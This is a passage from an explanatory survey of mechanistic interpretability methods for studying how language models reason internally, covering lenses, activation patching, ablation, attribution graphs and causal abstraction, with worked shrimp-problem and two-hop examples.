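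Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) copies an activation from one run of the model into a second run on a different prompt. The second prompt is written to make the model describe the activation's content, which it can do in whole phrases. However, the remaining layers of the second run may work out a result that the original activation did not yet contain.

At Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected the logit lens for the differences between layers. They measured how a small change to an activation at one layer changes the final-layer activations at the same token and later ones. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over 1,000 texts to get one matrix *J* per layer, and then computed

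softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J***h**)).

The logit lens is the special case in which *J* changes nothing. The averaging is meant to pick out words that an activation makes the model likely to say in general, rather than only in the present context. They call this method the Jacobian lens and applied it mostly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows some of what they decoded, including one example from Claude Opus 4.5 (the long calculation).

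| Task | Decoded from the activations | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider | 8 |
| Calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21, then 42, then 49 | 49 |
| Copy a sentence about a painting while thinking about 3² − 2 | nine, then seven | The sentence |
| Continue a couplet whose first line ends in "night" | fight | A line ending in "fight" |

The long calculation shows most clearly when each result appears. The number 21 reached the top of the ranking about 71% of the way through the model's layers, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. A person would do the steps in the same order.

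Gurnee and colleagues also compared lenses on six kinds of prompt with known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens recovered the most concepts on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on questions that combine two facts. The tuned lens, an older method that trains a correction for each layer to predict the model's output, did worst. It tended to show the final answer from the early layers on, which hid the intermediate concepts.

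Plenty of text mentions webs and eight legs together, so decoding "spider" doesn't prove that the model needed it to answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider component of the activations with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

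Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest decoded components at each token, except for words the model was about to write, and tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice exams, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage, but fell sharply on analogies, simple ciphers, translation and questions that combine two facts. On GSM8K, the removal hurt performance much less when the model could write a chain of thought than when it had to answer directly. They suggest that the model doesn't have to hold the steps internally when it can write them down.

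The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. It also lists words without showing how they are related. If it listed 15 and 30 for the shrimp problem, we couldn't tell whether the model had assigned 15 minutes to peeling or to sautéing, as the faulty solution that also reached 45 did.

### Reasoning trees from attention

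Earlier, in 2023, Hou and colleagues tried to recover the connections between steps with MechanisticProbe, which predicts them as a tree from the model's attention weights. In a tree for the shrimp problem, 45 would be at the top, with 15 and 30 below it and the numbers from the question at the bottom.

Pan and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 and LLaMA on both artificial and natural tasks. They report that the models often seemed to work through problems layer by layer, with lower layers selecting the relevant statements and higher layers carrying out the steps. This was early evidence of ordered processing, though the models are now very old. Attention shows where information comes from, but not what the model does with it. For example, a model could attend to 90 and 30 whether it correctly divided them or mistakenly subtracted them.

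### The missing middle of a two-hop question

A two-hop question combines two facts without naming the link between them. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can recall that Stevie Wonder sang the song and then that his mother was Lula. Researchers call the link, here Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity. These questions suit decoding well because the bridge entity's name doesn't appear in the question, whereas the shrimp problem contains a 30 that has nothing to do with time.

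Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three sizes of LLaMA-2 on 45,595 such prompts. They applied the logit lens to the activation at the end of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'" to find the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". Then they changed the description so that it no longer referred to him, and checked whether the probability fell. By chance, it would fall half the time.

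They changed the description in two ways. Replacing "Superstition" with "Thriller" can't rule out a simple association, because the title "Superstition" might evoke Stevie Wonder regardless of the rest of the phrase. Replacing "the singer" with "a plagiarist" is a stricter test because it leaves the title in place. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the original description gave the higher probability, at the best layer. The last column is for a test of whether the model uses the bridge entity.

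| LLaMA-2 model | Different song | Different relation | Bridge entity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 71 | 63 | 64 |
| 13 billion | 72 | 64 | 65 |
| 70 billion | 78 | 76 | 61 |

The largest model did almost as well on the stricter test, so association with the title can't explain most of its result. Larger models also identified the bridge entity more often.

Decoding can't show whether the model goes on to use Stevie Wonder to find his mother. Yang and colleagues therefore nudged the activation in the direction that most increased his decoded probability. They checked whether the model's predictions then became more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the similarity by

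−½*H*(*p*, *q*) − ½*H*(*q*, *p*),

where *p* and *q* are the two distributions over the next token, and *H* is the cross-entropy, which is high when one distribution gives low probability to tokens that the other considers likely.

The nudge increased the similarity in only 61% to 65% of cases, again compared with 50% by chance, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. The measure also counts any increase, regardless of size, so it is a poor guide to how strongly the answer depends on the bridge entity. Results varied widely by type of question. For questions about the president of a country identified by its national anthem, the nudge increased the similarity more than 80% of the time in all three models.

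Pan and colleagues describe how Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to trace two-hop questions through the layers. Early layers usually identified the bridge entity and later layers used it, but in many of the failures the bridge entity appeared too late. Biran and colleagues also tested this explanation by patching.

### Two-hop questions without shortcuts

A model can sometimes answer a two-hop question without retrieving the bridge entity. Suppose we ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so her name and the answer often appear together in text, and a model could answer correctly from that association without retrieving her birth year.

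Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to this kind of shortcut. They built a new set of 7,232 questions in which the subject and the answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for the models' training data. They also excluded correct answers that a model still gave when the question no longer named the subject. They then measured how often a model that knew both facts separately could combine them without writing the bridge entity.

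On average, models succeeded about a third as often as on a similar set without these precautions. Both the questions and the scoring differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't prove that the models had used shortcuts on all the other questions, because people and facts that often appear together may be more familiar and so easier to combine.

The best of the 41 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, succeeded on only 8.4% and 7.6% of the questions. These averages mostly measure how well models can use an unstated year, because the bridge entity is a year in about 96% of the questions. The two models succeeded on 6.7% and 5.7% of those questions, but on 82.6% and 84.5% of the questions where the bridge entity was a country. When GPT-4o could write a chain of thought, it combined the facts 92.8% of the time.

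Yang and colleagues then used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entities inside Mistral 7B. They decoded countries more often than years, which suggests that models often fail on the year questions because they never clearly identify the year. But Mistral 7B is much smaller than GPT-4o, so the two models may fail for different reasons.

OLMo 7B's developers published its training data in order, which makes it possible to check directly for shortcuts. Of the 110 questions for which the model learned both facts and was unlikely to be guessing, it answered 13 correctly at some point in training. For 12 of those 13, it had learned the separate facts first. No training text contained both the subject and the answer, so even this small model could occasionally combine facts internally.

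### Present but unused

Decoding can show that a result is present in the activations and at which layer it becomes readable, but not that the model uses it. Asked how long it takes to peel and sauté some shrimps, a model could work out 15 minutes for peeling and 30 for sautéing, but get 45 by halving the number of shrimps instead of adding the two times. A probe would correctly find both times, even if the researcher had varied the problems carefully.

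Gurnee and colleagues found that a word could be decoded from a model's activations even during tasks that didn't rely on it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in languages that the text never named. With a Spanish passage, they could decode the word "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. When they swapped the "Spanish" component for "French", the model's answers changed from Spanish to French and from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and identified an inserted French sentence, so neither of those tasks relied on the decoded word.

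They also found that most of what a probe picks up may have little effect on the answer. For 90 two-hop questions, they built a simple probe for each bridge entity from average activations and split it into two parts. The part that the Jacobian lens could express in words accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest of the probe.

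A model can also use information that a lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right column, but the Jacobian lens showed no numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues asked it for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered correctly. It must have been tracking the length in some other form while it was writing, so a model may have computed a result that researchers fail to decode.

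## Changing activations to find what causes the answer

A probe can find the 15 minutes of peeling in a model's activations even when the model doesn't use that number to get its answer. Researchers test whether the answer depends on the 15 by changing the activation that carries it and checking whether the answer changes. The basic technique is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

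### Patching one activation

Two versions of the shrimp problem differ only in the peeling rate. Sautéing takes 30 minutes in both. At 6 shrimps a minute, peeling takes 15 minutes, so the answer is 45. At 9 a minute, peeling takes 10 minutes, so the answer is 40.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the version with 6 a minute, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the version with 9 a minute.
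3. In the patched run, the model reads the version with 9 a minute again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and token with the saved one. The later layers continue from there.
4. The researcher compares the outputs of the three runs.

Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the difference between 15 and 10 affects the answer.

To measure the effect, researchers often use logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose the logit of 45 minus the logit of 40 is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The normalised effect is

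(patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−2))/(3 − (−2)) = 0.8.

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean output. If the clean and corrupted outputs are close, the denominator is small and even a trivial change looks like a large effect.

The result also depends on how the two problems differ. Because sautéing takes 30 minutes in both versions, copying the activation that represents the 30 has no effect, even if the answer depends on it. To find that activation, the researcher would have to change the minutes per batch. Changing the number of shrimps would alter both times, making a large effect harder to interpret.

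### Tests of necessity and sufficiency

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer when everything else stays corrupted. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. It removes the component's output from a clean run, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. If the model still answers correctly, it didn't need that component.

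The two tests can disagree:

| What two components carry | Restore one in the corrupted run | Remove one from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both carry the peeling time, and either is enough | The answer recovers | The answer survives |
| One carries the peeling time and the other the sautéing time, and the corruption changed both | The answer does not recover | The answer is lost |

When two components carry the same information, removing either one alone has little effect, so both look useless. Some components start to compensate only after another is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed an attention layer from a language model and found that another layer compensated. A small effect from an ablation therefore doesn't show that a component was inactive in the normal run.

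A large effect from setting a component's activation to zero can also mislead, because later layers may never have received a zero from that component in training. The model may fail because those layers receive an unfamiliar input rather than because they lack the component's information. Replacing the activation with an average, or with one from another real prompt, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

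Researchers use these tests to look for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that supposedly carry out a particular behaviour. The best evidence for a circuit is that the behaviour disappears when researchers remove it and survives when they disable everything else.

### Moving an activation to an earlier layer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used patching to study why models fail at two-hop questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They tested six LLaMA and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. To exclude some shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model still answered correctly without the song's title or without the words "the performer of".

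In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity (here John Lennon) first became readable around layer 8 on average, at the end of the song's title. The answer, Yoko Ono, became readable around layer 17, at the last token of the question.

If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. Earlier layers do contain facts, since the model used facts stored there to identify Lennon. Biran and colleagues therefore took an activation from a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the activation at the same token in an earlier layer. This method, called back-patching, lets the model process its partial result a second time.

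Back-patching was tested on questions that a model got wrong even though it answered correctly when asked for each of the two facts separately. The table shows the percentage of these questions that four of the models got right with back-patching.

| Model | Failed questions | Patched at the end of the first hop | Patched at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 38.8 | 47.2 |
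| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66.3 | 56.4 |

These percentages are upper limits, because a question counted as repaired if any combination of source and target layers produced the right answer. A model with 40 layers has 780 combinations, and some might succeed by luck. Questions that the models had already answered correctly stayed correct 100% of the time, but they too needed only one combination that gave the right answer. A stricter test would use half of the questions to choose the layers and the other half to measure the repairs.

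Luck is unlikely to explain all the repairs, because they clustered in particular layers. At the last token of LLaMA 2 13B, for example, back-patching worked best from upper layers to lower ones. But the repairs are better evidence that extra processing helps than that the first hop came too late. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones, by at most three layers (in LLaMA 3 8B). In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

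Some failures have another explanation. According to Pan and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found that the model often represents the bridge entity so strongly that it outweighs the final answer. When Yu and colleagues added a mechanism that lets lower layers use information from higher ones, accuracy improved substantially. Biran and colleagues don't propose back-patching as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which layers to use, and they expect a chain of thought to work far better.

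### A small model that searches trees

Researchers can test an account of a model's whole procedure when the model is small and trained on a single task. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*). Each prompt lists the connections of a 16-node tree, then gives a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node with no children. The model must write the path from the root to the goal, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

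The model can't choose its first step correctly without looking ahead. Suppose A leads to B and C, C leads to D, and D leads to E, which is the goal. To move from A to C rather than to B, the model has to work out in one forward pass that E lies beyond C. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it does this by backward chaining, which means starting from the goal:

1. The first layer copies the start of each connection to the token for its end, so the token for E now also carries D. It also copies the goal, E, to the last token of the prompt.
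2. At the last token, the second layer looks for the connection that ends in E and copies D from it.
3. The third layer looks for the connection that ends in D and copies C.
4. C comes directly after A, where the path starts, so the model writes C.

Working backwards makes the problem much easier, because a node can have two children but only one parent. The model climbs one level per layer after the first, so with six layers it can climb five levels.

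To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from a different input that should carry the same information. The third layer should carry only the node two steps above the goal. If so, its attention output from any other tree with the same node in that place should work equally well. They measured the share of performance that survived as

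(*L*<sub>scrubbed</sub> − *L*<sub>random</sub>)/(*L*<sub>model</sub> − *L*<sub>random</sub>),

where *L* is the loss (lower is better) and "random" is a model that considers every token equally likely. The share was close to 100% for paths of up to five steps. This is stronger evidence than ordinary patching gives, because it tests what the activation represents as well as whether it matters.

For longer paths, the model also works backwards from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at tokens it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and then joins them. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the stored paths, predictions for paths of up to four steps didn't change, but those for paths of more than five steps changed considerably. When this general procedure isn't enough, even this nearly perfect model guesses, using a rule of thumb that favours children that aren't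 leaves, since a leaf leads nowhere unless it is the goal.

The experiment shows that training a transformer to predict the next token can produce a real search procedure. It is weak evidence that a general language model has one, because this model was trained only on trees. That training favored learning a method for trees and provided no facts or phrases the model could use as a shortcut. The format also helped, because it used separate tokens for a node as the start and as the end of a connection. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that their results don't support a claim of general reasoning ability.

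### Logic circuits in general models

Models trained on ordinary text are harder to analyze. Much of the work on them concerns attention heads, the parallel units that make up a self-attention step. Each head moves information between tokens in its own way.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for the value of C. C is true here, but it would be false if B were true. The problems covered 11 rules of logic and needed one or two steps. The models had to answer without writing a chain of thought.

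When Chen and colleagues replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with averages, the facts mattered most in early layers, the definition in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order across layers stayed the same when the definition came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text. Patching also showed that the effects were concentrated at the tokens that end each part, such as the truth value at the end of a fact.

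They sorted attention heads into three types by what the heads attend to. Splitting heads mark the boundaries between parts, transmission heads gather information within a part, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the truth values. The table shows the effect of removing the strongest heads of each type from Qwen3-14B. Each number is the change in the model's margin, which is the probability of the correct truth value minus that of the wrong one.

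| Heads removed | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | Random others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | +0.04 |

Qwen3-14B clearly depends on the heads that Chen and colleagues identified, but the evidence from other model families is weaker. Llama's accuracy fell from about 60% to about 55% almost regardless of which type of head they removed or how many. Removing random heads also badly damaged Mistral's performance.

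The difference may arise because Llama and Mistral got many of the analysed problems right by guessing, which would leave no reasoning to find. Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of problems for which a model got both versions right. Qwen3 did so for about 75% of the pairs, but Llama and Mistral did so for only 35% to 38% when the facts came first. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

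The choice of corruption also ruled out one effect in this study. When the definition came first and only a later fact differed, patching the definition had no effect. A model of this kind can't use later text when processing earlier text, so its activations for the definition were identical in both runs. Chen and colleagues recognise that the design guaranteed this result.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, looked for circuits that operate while a model writes its chain of thought. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. The prompt listed facts, rules such as "If K then U", and solved examples in a strict symbolic format. At each step, the model had to decide which facts to use, when it had enough of them, and which rule to apply. These decisions accounted for most of the tokens the models were unsure about.

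Nguyen and colleagues altered a fact, the conditions of two rules, the condition of the rule the model was about to use, or the search order in the solved examples. They then measured how much restoring each head raised the probability of the original choice. The important heads differed somewhat from one change to another, but some were important for several. In Llama, restoring a single head recovered more than 30% of the probability when the model had to choose a rule. The heads that read facts and rules were in earlier layers than those that made the choices.

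They then set the most important 3% or so of the heads to zero. The share of correct steps fell to nearly zero in all four models, from about 65% in Qwen3-8B and 50% in Llama. Zeroing a random 3% did much less damage. On the logic benchmarks PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, Phi-4's accuracy dropped to 44.6% and 29.2%, about what guessing would give with two and three possible answers, respectively. Phi-4 still wrote text in the right format, but the steps were wrong.

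The model also uses these heads for tasks other than deduction. Removing all of them lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, substantially more than removing random heads did, although the paper's introduction calls that loss slight. Part of the damage could also come from setting the heads' outputs to zero, because important heads probably have larger outputs than random ones, so zeroing them disturbs the model more. Random heads with equally large outputs would be a fairer comparison.

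Both studies provide good evidence that the identified heads are necessary, at least in some models, but little evidence that they are sufficient. Neither reports how much of a model's accuracy would remain if only those heads were working, so they don't establish what share of the behaviour these circuits explain. They also provide little information about the other main component of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately.

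### Attribution graphs

Attention heads often do several unrelated jobs, which makes them hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that breaks a model's computation into smaller parts. The method trains a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using a large set of features. Only a few features are active at any token, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model that is easier to interpret than the original.

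An attribution graph shows how the features influence each other and the output on one prompt. The strength of a connection is the activation of the earlier feature times a weight. For example, if a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and its weight towards a feature for saying "Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the software keeps only the most influential. This typically removes 90% of the features and other nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

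*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

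Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph's predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the clearest test, Lindsey and colleagues found the features for California using a prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the Dallas prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". It could not have got this answer from a stored link between Dallas and Austin, so its later layers must be able to take a state and produce its capital. The swap doesn't show how much the normal answer depended on the Texas features rather than on the stored link, because the researchers set the strength of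 the features themselves. Some other swaps needed stronger changes, especially when the new place wasn't an American state.

The graph is less reliable than the swap because it describes the replacement model rather than the original. Ameisen and colleagues used their largest transcoder to build a replacement for a small 18-layer model, then tested it on words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models' top predictions matched only half the time. To study a single prompt, they add a correction for every error and keep the original's attention patterns fixed. This makes the outputs match exactly, but the corrections have no interpretation, and the graph doesn't show why a head attended to one token rather than another.

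A transcoder can also match a model's outputs while using a different mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gave the same result, and the standard training penalty for using too many features encouraged this. The paper also reports preliminary signs of the problem in real language models. In the Dallas example, this gives more reason to doubt the shortcut than the Texas step, because the known error removes intermediate steps.

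Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published examples as successes that show a mechanism can exist, and say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. We therefore can't infer from the Dallas graph how often Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons in two steps. Other groups can now look for more cases. According to the interpretability website Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations are working together to replicate and extend the method.

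### Changing part of an activation

Swapping Texas for California changes only some directions in an activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this kind of patch can be misleading, because it can make the model behave as if a variable had changed by switching on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

For example, suppose one part of a model has an activation with two numbers, (*a*, *b*). The number *a* equals the peeling time, but no later layer uses it. Later layers add 2*b* to the answer, but *b* is always 0. Other parts of the model calculate the answer.

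With 90 shrimps the activation is (15, 0), and with 120 it is (20, 0). Copying the whole activation from the second run into the first leaves *b* at 0, so the answer stays at 45. A researcher could instead patch only the direction in which *a* and *b* rise together. The difference between the two activations is (5, 0), and its component in that direction is (2.5, 2.5). Adding this component to the first activation gives (17.5, 2.5), and the answer becomes 45 + 2 × 2.5 = 50.

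The patch worked only because it changed *b*, which never varies in normal use. But the result is what we would expect if this activation supplied the peeling time, since 20 + 30 = 50. Makelov and colleagues found such effects in real models, on a task about identifying people in a sentence and on factual recall.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would consider good. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

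The reply is right that a direction can be meaningful even if later layers don't use part of it, since a network may spread a variable over directions that it uses and directions that it doesn't. But the patch in the example is still misleading. Researchers can look for such cases by also patching the whole activation. If that has no effect but patching one direction does, this suggests a pathway that is normally inactive, though another part of the activation could also be cancelling the effect when the whole activation is patched.

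The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction changes the answer most, because they can select any direction that works, including one like this. Lindsey and colleagues took the Texas and California features from a transcoder that had learned to reproduce the model's own computation, rather than from such a search. They labelled and grouped the features before testing their effect on the answer.

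## Testing whether a model follows a stated algorithm

Activation patching can show that a model's answer depends on an activation without showing what the activation represents. In a stricter test, the researcher writes down an algorithm, proposes where the model stores each of its variables, and works out how the answer should change if one variable had a different value. If changing the corresponding activations changes the model's answers as predicted, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model, meaning a simpler description that predicts both the model's ordinary answers and the effects of such changes.

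### Swapping one variable

An algorithm for the shrimp problem could have two intermediate variables, the peeling time *P* and the sautéing time *S*:

*P* = *n*/*r*, *S* = *t* × *n*/*b*, answer = *P* + *S*.

For 90 shrimps this gives 15 + 30 = 45, and for 120 it gives 20 + 40 = 60.

To test whether the model uses *S*, the researcher takes the activation that is supposed to hold the sautéing time in the 120-shrimp run and patches it into the 90-shrimp run. Patching a named variable this way is called an interchange intervention. Making the same swap in the algorithm changes *S* from 30 to 40 and leaves *P* at 15, so the algorithm predicts 15 + 40 = 55, which is not the answer to either problem.

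| Answer after the swap | What the swapped activation probably carried |
|---|---|
| 55 | The sautéing time, or something that determines it |
| 50 | The peeling time |
| 60 | Both times, the number of shrimps, or the finished answer |
| 45 | Nothing that the model still needed |

An answer of 55 doesn't show whether the activation holds the sautéing time or the number of batches, since going from three batches to four also makes the sautéing time 40 minutes. The researcher can test this by inserting the activation from a 120-shrimp problem in which each batch takes 12 minutes. The answer should be 63 if the activation holds the sautéing time, which is now 48 minutes, and 55 if it holds the number of batches, which is still four. The theory doesn't specify which swaps to try, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes, so researchers have to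 choose pairs of problems for which the answer would differ between the alternatives.

Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of problems. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that if each problem is paired only with itself, IIA is the same as ordinary accuracy.

A model can give the right output for every input and still fail this test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is correct on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each can be swapped between 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 possible swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's prediction on six of them, for an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA)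 of 81.25%. Eight of the 32 swaps pair an input with itself, so they always match, and on the other 24 the network matches the prediction 75% of the time.

### Learning where a variable is

The sautéing time is unlikely to have a single number in the activation to itself. It may be spread over hundreds of numbers that also carry other information, so copying some of them would change more than the sautéing time. Distributed alignment search, the subject of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), deals with this by learning a rotation **R**, which describes the same activation in new coordinates. It swaps some of the new coordinates and then rotates back:

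**h**<sub>new</sub> = **R**⁻¹[(1 − **m**) ∘ **Rh**<sub>90</sub> + **m** ∘ **Rh**<sub>120</sub>].

Here **h**<sub>90</sub> and **h**<sub>120</sub> are the activations from the two shrimp problems. The vector **m** has a 1 for each coordinate assigned to the sautéing time and a 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The software makes a swap, compares the model's output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts **R** to bring the two closer. It repeats this over many pairs of problems without changing the model's weights.

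Training pushes the rotation towards producing 55, so getting 55 on the training problems is weak evidence that the model follows the algorithm. The score has to come from new problems, preferably ones that differ from the training problems in more than their numbers.

### Price comparison in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. The prompt told the model to say yes only if a price was between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms that would all answer every question correctly, so final answers couldn't distinguish them.

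One algorithm for deciding whether a price is between two limits first records whether the price is above the lower limit, then checks the upper limit. Suppose the limits are $2 and $6. The right answer is no for both $1, which is too low, and $9, which is too high. In the $9 run, the algorithm records that the price is above the lower limit. If a researcher copies that record into the $1 run, a model that follows the algorithm should answer yes, because $1 is also below the upper limit. As with 55 in the shrimp problem, neither original run gives this answer.

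The table shows each algorithm's best IIA across the layers and tokens tested, and the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | 60% |
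| The two limits as a single unit | 72% | 60% |

The first two algorithms clearly did better, and they are compatible, since the second adds a variable to the first. Wu and colleagues also tested whether the rotation worked on prompts it hadn't been trained on. A rotation trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 94% with those limits and 95% when they changed them to $2.51 and $5.51. Another rotation still scored 83% when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

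They also ran the search on a LLaMA model with random weights. The search reached up to 69%, about the same as always predicting the most frequent answer, and fell to 0% when they changed the prompts. So the search can find a weak pattern by chance, but the pattern doesn't carry over to new prompts as Alpaca's did.

These results are good evidence that Alpaca checked the price against each limit. They don't show how it compared two prices, because none of the algorithms breaks that comparison into smaller steps. The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker because, as Wu and colleagues accept, a failed search doesn't prove that a variable is absent. The model might represent it in a way that no rotation can isolate.

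### How language models add

Addition is a better test of what "following an algorithm" means because there are several quite different ways to add. Researchers have studied in detail how a few models do addition and have described their findings in very different terms.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLPs in the second half of the model produced the answer. This circuit kept 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on the researchers' measure when they replaced everything outside it with averages. In those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each of the four operations.

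Many of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was strongly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as a number being even. Each neuron also raises the scores of many wrong answers, but together they can single out the right one. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another does so for answers that end in 8, and a third for answers from 140 to 160. Only 158, the right answer, is raised by all three.

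Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy, initially 95%, by an average of 29 points on problems that fit the type's pattern, and by less on other problems. They then predicted from a problem's numbers which types it depended on, and removed neurons of all those types together. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

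Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They studied all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. They found that the models represent a number *a* roughly as a combination of

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

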